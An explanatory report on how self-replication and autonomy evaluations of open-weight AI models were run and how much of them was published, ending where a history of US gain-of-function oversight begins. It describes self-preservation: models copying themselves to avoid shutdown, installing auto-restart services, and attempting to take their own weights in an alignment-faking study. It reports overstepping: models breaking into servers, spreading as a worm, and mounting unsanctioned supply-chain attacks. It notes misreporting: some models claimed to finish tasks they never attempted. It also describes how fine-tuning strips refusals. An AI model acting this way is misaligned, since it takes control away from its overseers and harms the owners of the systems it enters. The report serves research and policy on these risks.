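# Who may publish dangerous capability research on open-weight AI models: national rules and the lessons of gain-of-function policy

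## What is dangerous capability research on open-weight models?

Dangerous capability research on open-weight models is the study of whether AI models that anyone can download are able to do things that could cause severe harm. Researchers test, for example, whether a model can break into computers, give useful help to someone making a biological weapon, or work for long periods with nobody directing it. Some test self-replication, in which a model sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. Defenders learn from the results what to prepare for, but an attacker may also learn which model to pick and how to use it. Researchers, companies and governments therefore disagree about how much of the work should become public.

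### What a release of weights gives away

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the model's answers, so the finished weights hold what the model has learned. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

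Most people use AI through a company's service, either by typing into an app or by having their own software send requests over a programming interface (an API). Some companies also let customers train a model further on the company's machines. In each case the weights stay on the company's computers. In an open-weight release, the developer puts the weights online, and anyone with the hardware can run and modify them. Such a release is usually not "open source" in the programmer's sense, because the developer withholds the training data and code. The licence may forbid certain uses, but licences are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes that the licence expressly prohibited.

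A company that runs its own model can watch for abuse, close accounts and replace the model quickly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and after outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous one. It could not do the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than 3 million times a month. Websites that host models can take a file down, which stops many casual users, but copies survive on private machines and other sites. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and anyone who wants the flaw will keep the old file.

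The safeguards that come with a model do not solve the problem either. Filters that screen requests and answers are separate programs, and a user who runs the model at home can leave them out. Refusals trained into the weights are slightly harder to remove, but fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of chosen examples, can undo them. Casper and colleagues report that the best defences withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning by people other than their inventors. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars. Developers get more durable protection by removing hazardous material from the training data beforehand, although a model that never learned a subject can still use a textbook that a user gives it.

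*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should judge the risk of an open-weight model by what a skilled and well-funded outsider could extract from it, whereas a closed model can be judged as its provider runs it. The framework comes from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, which releases open-weight models itself. It describes how access to the model GLM-5.3 went first to vetted security partners, then to a wider public through an API, and finally to everyone as downloadable weights. Staging a release this way gives time for testing, but publishing the weights is still irreversible.

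There are still good reasons to release weights. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims, and some studies of a model's inner workings are impossible without the weights. Hospitals and firms can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Open-weight models are also capable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that they trail the best closed models by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability.

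### How a dangerous capability evaluation works

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. The evaluators choose a harmful outcome, work out which steps lead to it, and turn those steps into tasks with clear criteria for success. They then give the model some tools in an isolated computer environment, run it repeatedly, and count how often it succeeds. An autonomy evaluation uses this method to test how long or complex a task a model can finish without human help. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that leading developers have written capability thresholds into their safety policies, including thresholds for autonomous replication, and promise tighter security when evaluations show that a model is near one.

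A model that fails such a test may still have the ability being tested, because the testers may not have got the best out of it, so failure is less informative than success. Getting the best out of a model is called elicitation, and it includes better prompts, more computing time, extra tools and further training. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's ability that doesn't describe the elicitation used is only a claim about one test configuration. It cites a finding by METR, which evaluates AI models, that elicitation made far more difference on certain tasks than the choice of model version. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice requires signatories to match their elicitation to the abilities of likely misusers.

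Much elicitation work goes into the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and act in steps. A language model alone only produces text. The harness carries out the commands in that text, returns the results to the model and prompts it for the next step. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects cases in which only the harness changed. On one set of programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% with one harness and 34% with another, and GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%.

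A harness that makes one model more dangerous may not do the same for others. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), which reran the same model in the same harness to measure chance variation, found that no harness led consistently across models. It also cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so some of the large gaps in scores may reflect how carefully the harness was connected. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, likewise found that the same harness helped some models and hurt others. A score therefore applies only to a particular combination of model and harness, and a harness that makes one open-weight model good at a harmful task may do little for the next.

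Evaluators also separate capability from propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. A model that copies itself to another machine because a tester told it to has shown a capability. Testing its propensity to do so unprompted requires a different experiment. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), systems with similar abilities differed predictably in performance because they differed in traits such as risk aversion. Propensity is also harder to test than capability, since some models now recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so a reassuring result about its tendencies covers only unaltered copies.

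The distinction matters a good deal for self-replication, because a closed model would have to steal its own weights before it could copy them, whereas an open-weight model can download them from a public website. That removes one obstacle, but the model might not try to copy itself, and its copies might not survive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* treats replication tests as early evidence about one component of a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of the risks that open release aggravates, because there isn't substantial evidence that it does so, but they keep it among the "red lines", the unacceptable outcomes that should halt a release.

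### Four activities under one name

The word "research" covers four activities here, and a rule that suits one may suit another badly. The mildest is measuring, in which a team gives a released model tasks without modifying it and records the results. In harness-building, the team writes software that helps the model get further towards a harmful goal than it would with ordinary tools. In strengthening, the team trains the model further so that it gets better at the dangerous task or stops refusing it. The fourth is publishing, which is a separate decision about any of the other three. A laboratory can strengthen a model, keep it private and announce only that it did so, or it can release a powerful harness without having measured anything carefully.

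Measuring produces knowledge, while the other two kinds of laboratory work also produce code or new weights that anyone can use. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the earlier edition of the agenda, makes a similar distinction. It says rivals share an interest in some research on assessing dangerous capabilities, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, as opposed to testing for them, could be sensitive to share.

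In practice, the line between measuring a dangerous capability and strengthening it is blurred. Testing an agent requires some harness, and a tester who refuses to strengthen an open-weight model will underestimate what an attacker could make it do. For this reason, Casper and colleagues consider tests under hostile modification necessary, and they complain that such tests are rare. They knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests done before release. That developer, OpenAI, reported that the modified versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. Strengthening a model can therefore be responsible safety work, and a rule that banned it outright would leave developers and governments guessing how dangerous a model could become.

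A company can stop research on its closed model by refusing a researcher access or suspending the account. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) mentions proposals for "safe harbors" that would protect good-faith testers from this. Nobody has the same power over an open-weight model stored on the researcher's own hard disk, so people outside the team often have no say until publication.

### What a publication can contain

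A paper on a dangerous capability can include anything from one sentence to a working model. The items below are ordered from least to most usable.

| Item | What it contains | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare finding | A statement that a model can or cannot do something | Learn that the attempt is worth making, or worth guarding against |
| Scores | Success rates by model, task and stage | Choose the ablest model and see where attempts break down |
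| Task descriptions | The set-up, the tools and the conditions for success | Rebuild the test, with skill and time |
| Transcripts | The record of what the model wrote and did at each step | Study a successful attempt and imitate it |
| Harness | The working software around the model | Run the attempt again with the same model |
| Modified weights | A model with the ability strengthened or the refusals removed | Use the ability directly |

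Each step down the table also gives honest readers more to check. They have to take a bare finding on trust. The 2026 edition of the Singapore agenda asks evaluators to document the system version, the environment, the task, the elicitation procedure and the criteria for success, and someone trying to repeat a harmful result would need much of the same information. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) describes the same conflict for AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. Sharing detailed methods would enable more institutes to run evaluations, but a leak could help malicious actors draw out the capabilities being tested. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that transcripts let outsiders catch mistaken methods but might reveal hazardous information, and it suggests redaction. *STREAM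 (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, lets a third party vouch for details that a developer reasonably believes it should not publish.

The order in the table is only approximate. A transcript of a model failing may be harmless, while a very exact task description can serve as instructions. Modified weights come last because they save the reader the most work. Tse and colleagues point out that one professional team can remove a model's safeguards and put the result online, so ordinary users need not make difficult modifications. The largest models still require expensive hardware, which limits who can run them, even when the modified weights are available.

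Each of these items also stays useful for longer when a model's weights are open. When someone publishes a trick that works on a closed model, the company can block it, often within days. A harness that works on an open-weight model keeps working for as long as anyone has a copy of that model. Computer security researchers usually wait for a fix before they publish. Waiting achieves less with open-weight models, but it still gives defenders time to secure the systems that the model might attack.

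The marginal risk of a publication is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it. Bengio and colleagues apply this measure to model releases, but it also suits papers about models. Reprinting a well-known prompt, for example, adds almost no risk. But Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one. A series of papers that each slightly improve a harness could have this effect.

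### Dual use, gain of function and information hazards

Biologists faced the same difficulty earlier, and much of the vocabulary comes from their disputes. Dual-use research is research whose results can be used both to protect and to harm. The label describes what others could do with a result, not the researcher's motives. For example, a study of how a virus evades vaccines can help both a vaccine designer and a weapon maker.

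Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it, such as altering bacteria to produce a drug, is uncontroversial. Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous are disputed, especially since two teams sought to publish work on H5N1 bird flu in 2011. Of the four AI activities, strengthening looks most like gain-of-function research, and harness-building resembles it more loosely.

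An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. It differs from the risk of a laboratory accident because an accurate paper can cause harm even if nothing escapes from the lab. Peer review offers little protection, since reviewers look for errors and correct information can still be dangerous. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, would have evaluators explain how they balance transparency against the risk of misuse when deciding which details to disclose.

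That still leaves the choice with the evaluators. One alternative is prepublication review, in which someone other than the authors checks a result before it becomes public. Another is tiered disclosure, which gives the public, vetted researchers and governments different amounts of detail. Either arrangement needs someone with the authority to run it, and it is far from clear who that would be for a model that people can download in any country. The remaining questions are which of the six items may be published, who may publish them, and who decides.

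## What have self-replication and autonomy evaluations shown, and what did their authors release?

The first tests of self-replication examined the necessary skills one at a time. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. The team, which later became METR, wrote twelve tasks, such as installing a small language model on a rented server. OpenAI and Google DeepMind ran similar tasks on their own models in 2024 and reported that the models failed most of them. Several groups have since tested the whole process of self-replication, mostly with open-weight models because a closed model has no access to its own weights.

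### Copying onto a machine the model can already use

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported the first complete self-replication by AI models. They put two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, into a harness that let them run commands on a computer. They told each model in one sentence to replicate itself on that computer, then did not intervene. A trial succeeded if a separate copy, with its own model server and agent program, was running at the end. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine of ten. Neither model ever refused. In three trials Llama never identified what a copy of itself would need, and in one failed attempt a model shut down its own server while trying to clear an obstacle.

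With only ten trials per model, the success rates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 76% for Llama and from about 60% to 98% for Qwen. But a single success is enough to show that a model can do the task.

The team printed the complete log of one successful trial, with every command and the model's reasoning at each step, and gave "rigor and scientific integrity" as the reason. They masked the file paths with asterisks and did not explain why.

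Three months later the group published a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). They tested 32 models ten times each, and this time the copy had to run in a separate container, an isolated part of a server that behaves like another machine. The model had to gain access to the container, transfer its files, install and start the language model, and start the agent program. The researchers left some required software off the list that came with the files, so the model had to identify what was missing. Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. The best two, Mistral Large and Qwen 2.5 32B, succeeded in 70% of trials. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, also succeeded. The paper gives that model's success rate as 10% in one place and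 30% in another, and some passages still count nine successful systems instead of eleven.

More capable models self-replicated more often. Success rates had a correlation of 0.69 with scores on LiveBench, a broad test of language models, and no model scoring below about 39 succeeded. The ability to self-replicate seems to come with ordinary command-line skill, which makes it hard to train out of a model without also making the model worse at legitimate work. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty when they discuss removing AI-related material from training data.

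An obvious objection is that this set-up made copying easy. The instruction included the login details for the target machine, which was undefended and had a suitable graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs large models. The weights and their startup scripts were in the model's own working folder. For a human administrator, this would be a routine installation. Pan and colleagues reply that acquiring resources and replicating are separate abilities, and that people increasingly give AI agents access to other machines or leave passwords where an agent can read them. That is a fair reply, but it means the experiments show only that a model with access to a suitable machine could install a copy of itself there. They provide little evidence about whether it could find, pay for or break into such a machine.

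The more dramatic scenarios in the two papers need similar care. In one, a model read a notice that it would be shut down for an upgrade and copied itself to another server. Nobody had mentioned replication, but the model had been told to keep the system running and preserve ongoing processes during the upgrade, and copying itself was one way to do that. In another, the model set up a service that restarted it whenever somebody killed it, but the researchers had told it to prevent itself from being killed.

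The 2025 paper argues for openness and criticises OpenAI and Google DeepMind for releasing too little detail about their harnesses for anyone to tell whether their models had failed because they lacked the ability or because the tests had not elicited it. The Fudan team therefore published the full design of its own harness, the layout of the files and a procedure for making the copy by hand. It described the harness as general-purpose, with no special features for dangerous abilities. The project's website, Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, advertises the same work as a "novel capability elicitation technique" that should inspire researchers worldwide. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, since a generic harness is a measuring tool and an optimised one is closer to harness-building. Most of the published procedure is the normal way to install a language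 model, so publishing it probably added little risk. Neither the 2025 paper nor the website mentions holding anything back.

### Testing the harder parts separately

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) covers the steps that models in the Fudan experiments did not have to perform themselves. The Institute, a government body, divided autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining the weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it running while people try to regain control. It built 20 families of tasks to test these abilities, with simulated versions of outside services such as cloud providers and payment processors. *SOCK* (2025), a smaller benchmark, combines five command-line tasks into a single replication score for open-weight and closed models.

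The Institute tested seven leading models. The best had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of nine. This is a generous measure, since a model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency. All of them failed the identity check, which required a convincing photograph and a matching identity document, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running. Some also reported finishing tasks they had not attempted, or identified the environment as a simulation and refused to continue. Either behaviour could make a model's score understate its ability.

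The test measures each part of the task separately. A model that can't do the parts probably can't do the whole, but the Institute says that a model that can do every part might still fail to put them together. The Fudan test joined the steps into one task but left out the difficult ones.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that success on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute says this improvement appears only in controlled, simplified environments. It published the structure of RepliBench, short descriptions of sample tasks and the scores. It did not say in its announcement of the benchmark whether it had withheld anything, but it says in the trends report that it left out the details of high-risk tasks "to prevent misuse".

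Models' scores on the Institute's autonomy evaluations rose in the same period. In late 2023 the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time at software tasks that would take a human expert an hour. By mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40% of the time. The length of the computer security tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. Better harnesses contributed too. In late 2024, the best outside harness raised average success on a public set of programming problems by almost 40% compared with a minimal harness.

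Those trend lines follow the best model available at each date. The AI Security Institute, using external data, estimates that open-weight models are four to eight months behind. If that held, open-weight models reached the mid-2025 level of autonomy between late 2025 and early 2026. METR estimated in 2026 that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, a figure Palisade Research cites in the study described below. At that pace, a lag of four to eight months means that open-weight models can complete tasks a quarter to half as long as the best closed models can. This is an inference from two averages, and a particular model could do better or worse.

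### Would a model copy itself without being told to?

Nearly all of these experiments ordered the model to replicate, so they measured capability. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure propensity in 21 models. They gave the agent a realistic job in which extra copies might help, and didn't mention replication. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where they work, had taken the same approach in its wider risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

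In the first setting, the agent ran an online service that was getting more requests than it could handle. The agent could add instances of the service, and the researchers measured an overuse rate, the share of trials in which it added more than the job required. Their overall risk score multiplies the replication rate by the average of the overuse rate and a scaled count of all copies made, so a model must replicate to excess to score high. Qwen 2.5 72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated in all ten trials, but only Qwen added more instances than required, and it did so every time.

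In the second setting, an outside process was shutting down instances of the service that the agent had to keep available. The ranking changed completely, with Claude Sonnet 4 going from 0% overuse to 90% and Qwen 2.5 72B going from 100% to 0%. The test therefore doesn't measure a stable trait of the model.

Zhang and colleagues greatly overstate their results when they conclude that over half the models show a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. Agents assigned to keep a service fast did so by adding instances, as human operators do, and some added too many. The closed models' weights stayed on their developers' computers throughout, so an extra "Claude" was another program sending requests to Anthropic. In the second setting, the researchers counted escape to a new, separate deployment as completing the task.

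Some of the paper's detailed claims do not match its tables. According to the text, the Claude models stopped replicating when told not to use cluster resources, but in the table Claude Sonnet 4 still replicated in every trial. Also according to the text, step-by-step reasoning lowered Qwen3 32B's risk score from 0.85 to 0.70 in the second setting. Yet the overuse rate was 40% without reasoning and 70% with it, and under the paper's formula an overuse rate of 40% cannot produce a score above 0.70. The finding that a threat of shutdown made one model disregard its restrictions is based on an increase in replication from two trials in ten to three.

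They released the prompts and the source code. In their ethics statement, they call the work dual-use and justify it as a framework for evaluating risk, not for building better replicators. The statement doesn't mention withholding anything.

Other evidence on propensity is thin and mixed. By the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. Greenblatt and colleagues found in 2024 that Claude 3 Opus tried to take its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, but only after they fine-tuned it on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The rate in the control condition was 0.5%. In September 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra is a closed model, and it was attacking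 rather than replicating, but the finding makes it harder to assume that models will go no further than their instructions.

### Breaking in first: the Palisade experiments

Fudan supplied the login details, which was the largest gap in its demonstration. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research did not supply them. They told a model to break into a server, extract login details and install a working copy of a language model there, along with its harness. They recorded eight milestones. Four concern the break-in: finding the web application on the server, obtaining login details, logging in, and gaining full control of the machine. The other four concern copying: finding the model's files, transferring the weights, starting the model on the new machine, and getting it to answer requests. A run counted as a success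 only if it reached the eighth milestone.

The open-weight models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied themselves. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models could not, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. The often-quoted 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 measures how well one model hacks a server and installs another. Air and colleagues present it as a forecast of what open-weight models will be able to do when they catch up.

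They also leave refusals out of their headline rates. The table gives both versions for every model that produced at least one working copy.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Rate without refusals | Rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
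| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to fit on one data-centre GPU, produced a working copy in 16 of 59 runs (27%), nearly twice the rate of GPT-5.4, which did so in 12 of 82 (15%). The claim that Qwen already matches GPT-5.4 depends on excluding refusals, of which Qwen had 11 and GPT-5.4 had 46. Without them, the rates are 16/48 and 12/36, both 33%. Even then the match is loose, because the samples are small and the 95% interval for each rate runs from roughly 20% to 50%.

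An estimate of what an attacker could do with an open-weight model should exclude refusals, because the attacker can reword the request or train the refusals away. For a closed model, the estimate should include them, because the attacker has to deal with refusals and also risks losing the account. Excluding refusals could also skew the results. The researchers used 22 versions of the instructions, and the remaining runs may over-represent the versions that models accept, which may be easier or harder to carry out than the rest.

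The milestones show where attempts failed. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 of its runs and produced two working copies. Opus 4.5 gained control in all 37 of the runs it didn't refuse and produced six. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of 36 and produced 29. Breaking into these servers was already easy for Claude a year earlier, so the rise in the success rate from 6% to 81% came almost entirely from better installation work. For Qwen3.5-122B, the largest drop came when the instance that broke in handed over to a second instance that did the copying. Of the 47 runs without a refusal, 30 gained full control of the server, but the second instance found the model's files in only 12. Air and colleagues did not tune the harness for any model, and they think a better one would help.

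#### The three-hop chain

A copy that can't make further copies is a limited threat, so the team also tested chains of copies. In the main version, it saved the state of a machine after a successful copy, started a new run from there, and aimed it at a server with a different weakness. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 19% of the time at the first hop, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If the hops were independent, an unattended chain of three would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. Counting refusals lowers the success rate at the third hop to about 1.4% (6 of 421 runs).

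The more striking demonstration used the better small model, Qwen3.6-27B, and no saved states. The researchers started it once, on a machine in Canada, with a single instruction. It broke into a server in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next copy to one in India. Each server had a different weakness to find. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the team stopped it while the last copy could still continue. This proves that a chain is possible, but one completed run isn't enough to estimate how often one would succeed.

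#### What the set-up left out

Air and colleagues acknowledge that the targets were easy. They wrote the web applications themselves and planted one simple weakness in each. Each application also stored login details for the underlying machine, which real ones rarely do. The targets had no firewall, limit on repeated attempts or software to detect intruders. The agent's instructions named the target, which had the GPUs and disk space needed for the model (about 119 gigabytes of disk space for Qwen3.5-122B). On the open internet, an agent would first have to find a machine that was reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough. The team thinks this search is probably the main obstacle, but did not test it.

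The experiment is still informative. Fudan had shown that models can copy themselves to an open machine, and Palisade showed that they can first break into a weakly secured one. No one has yet measured how far they are from doing the same on a defended network.

Palisade published nearly everything, including the scores, the full instructions, the code for the experimental set-up and the records of individual runs. In the main text, it doesn't discuss whether to hold anything back or give a reason for releasing so much. The release is partly defensible, because the harnesses for the open-weight models were general-purpose programming tools that anyone could already download, and the attacks worked on servers built to be attacked. But the records show which approaches worked and where runs failed, which would help someone build a better harness.

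### A worm that carries its own model

A worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so patching the weaknesses they exploit stops them. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues describe a worm they built that works out a new attack for each machine. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, brought the paper to a wider audience in August through his newsletter, under a headline about self-sustaining AI viruses.

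The worm runs on an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU. When it captures a machine with a GPU, it installs the model there and uses the stolen computing power to keep going. Captured machines without a GPU, including small connected devices, send their queries to the machines with GPUs. No company hosts the model, so none can cut off the worm's access to it. The researchers, most of them in Toronto, ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 simulated machines. On average it gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. The copying continued for up to seven generations. The worm also read published security notices and used them to exploit three weaknesses that became public only after the model's training had ended.

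Single attempts failed more often than these totals suggest. Clark, in *Import AI 467* (2026), gives success rates of about 80% for finding the weakness, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for installing a copy, which multiply to about 37%. The worm did better because its copies kept retrying machines that earlier attempts had failed to compromise. With a 37% chance each time, two independent tries would succeed 60% of the time. A low success rate per attempt is therefore little reassurance when the software can keep trying for a week.

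The network was again easier to attack than a real company's, where most machines would be harder to enter and some would raise an alarm. Every machine on it had at least one planted weakness, and there were no active defenses. The worm also started with help from GPUs outside the network. Much of its success came from the harness, which gave a fairly small model the technical facts it lacked. Guan and colleagues argue that earlier studies dismissed small models because they tested them without such support.

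Guan and colleagues withheld the harness. The public paper describes its general structure but omits parts of its reasoning process, the tools and other operational details, and only the team can access the source code and experimental data. They say the omitted material could speed up the writing of malware, and they considered whether other researchers needed each detail to understand the threat. They also don't name the model, and they don't separately explain why. Before release, they consulted their university and informed several Canadian government bodies. They promise to publish the test environment and their containment methods, and are working with the university on a way for vetted researchers to request the rest.

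The team also held back during the research, giving the worm no means of hiding and making no changes that would only have made it stealthier. On several occasions the agent rewrote its own code after an attempt failed, in some cases to get around security controls on the machine. Limits inside the agent's own software would not have contained it, but the team enforced them from the computers that hosted the simulated machines.

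### Replication by training a successor

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), published in November and the newest paper with "self-replicating" in its title, addresses a different question, which is whether language models could reproduce and evolve as living things do. A model that copies its weight file makes a perfect copy. Natural selection needs variation, so such a model replicates but does not evolve.

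Hintze therefore had tiny models reproduce in another way. Each model outputs a short program, and a controlled environment runs it to train a new model on the program's own text. The new model then outputs the program again, sometimes with errors that act as mutations. The first model had about 1.2 million parameters, tens of thousands of times fewer than the models in the Fudan and Palisade studies. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring were exact copies. All the mutations were fatal, because almost any change breaks a program. When Hintze added passages that the computer ignores, harmless mutations appeared in them and passed to later generations.

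Larger models can write such programs. Five of nine flagship models produced one that replicated, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of 18 smaller models run locally did. But a large model can't yet reproduce itself this way. Hintze tried to have a small language model teach a successor and found that passing on even part of its knowledge would take billions of words of text and days of computing.

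This is mildly reassuring about the risk that Fudan and Palisade studied, because copies made by the method that works don't evolve, and the method that produces evolution doesn't scale. Hintze also expects that the covert spread of a large model would be easy to detect. Air and colleagues are less confident, because large file transfers are routine wherever people work with AI, and a copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the median company needs ten days to notice an intruder. Hintze's experiments ran without network access, and the paper prints both the ancestor's program and the prompt used to ask other models for one. There is no sign in the paper that anything was withheld for fear of misuse.

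### How replication left two company safety frameworks

As these results accumulated, two leading developers reduced the role of replication in their own rules. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed autonomous replication among the abilities that required stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. Version 2.0, from October 2024, made it a "checkpoint", which no longer required those safeguards. Version 3.0, from 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds.

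OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, gave its highest risk rating to a model that could survive and replicate "in the wild" with minimal instruction. The second version, from 2025, moved replication from the tracked categories to the research categories, so a model's ability to replicate can no longer hold up its release. Air and colleagues, who describe this change, do not report OpenAI's reasons for it.

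One possible justification for the change is that a closed model can't copy itself without its weights, so a company might reasonably concentrate on guarding them. That argument doesn't apply to open-weight models, which neither framework governed unless the company had released them itself. A company that no longer has to act on a replication result also has less reason to produce one. The public evidence then depends more on outside groups and government institutes, each of which decides for itself how much to publish.

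### Who published what

Decisions about what to release have varied widely so far. Palisade and the Toronto-led group worked on nearly the same danger within weeks of each other, but Palisade released its instructions, code and run records, while the Toronto-led group restricted all three. The difference partly reflects what each had to release, since Palisade had used ordinary harnesses and the Toronto-led group had built a powerful one. Of the academic and independent teams, only Guan and colleagues describe consulting anyone outside the project about what to publish.

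The table covers three of the six publishable items set out earlier. It leaves out findings and scores because all the studies published them, and modified weights because no study reports releasing a large model with its replication ability strengthened.

| Study | Task descriptions | Transcripts | Harness | Withheld, and the reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | One complete log | Design described | File paths in the log; no reason given |
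| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Yes, with a manual procedure | Excerpts | Full design, for the sake of transparency | Nothing named |
| AI Security Institute, RepliBench announcement | Short examples | No | General testing framework is public | No statement |
| AI Security Institute, trends report | General only | No | No | Details of high-risk tasks, to prevent misuse |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Yes, with prompts | No complete set mentioned | Source code | Nothing named |
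| Air and colleagues, 2026 | Yes, with prompts | Run records | Set-up code and scripts | Nothing named; no reason given for full release |
| Guan and colleagues, 2026 | In outline | No | General structure only | Code, tools, data and parts of the method, to avoid helping malware authors; the model's name, with no separate reason |
| Hintze, 2026 | Yes, with the prompt | No complete set mentioned | Ancestor program in full | Nothing named |

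## How has the United States overseen gain-of-function research?

Most of the teams that tested self-replication in AI models decided for themselves what to publish. American virologists have had less freedom since 2011, because the federal government funds much of their work and can attach conditions to the money. In fifteen years it has tried an advisory board, several sets of grant rules, a funding pause and finally a funding ban. These measures mostly determine which experiments get funded and have had much less effect on what scientists publish.

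| Instrument | What triggered review | Who decided | Did it reach publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity board, 2011–12 | Two finished papers on H5N1 bird flu | The board advised; authors and journals decided | Yes, as advice |
| Dual-use policies, 2012 and 2014 | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed agents | The funding agency, joined in 2014 by the researcher's institution | Yes, through grant terms |
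| H5N1 framework, 2013 | Proposals that might make H5N1 spread between mammals through the air | The health department | It favoured work whose results could be shared |
| Funding pause, 2014–17 | Gain-of-function work on influenza and certain coronaviruses | The White House and funding agencies | No |
| Review framework, 2017 | Proposals to create, transfer or use enhanced pandemic pathogens | The health department, through an anonymous committee | Yes, on the 2012 terms |
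| Merged policy, 2024 | A wider range of agents and experiments | Institutions and agencies, with a higher review for the riskiest work | Through plans to reduce risk |
| Executive order, May 2025 | Work that makes an agent more dangerous | Funding agencies | No |
| Policy of July 20, 2026 | Seven outcomes, with any biological agent | Agencies, advised by a new review body | Through grant terms, plus advice to journals |

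### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two teams tried to publish experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in the United States. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, had paid for both. The experiments were already over, so officials could only influence what the journals published.

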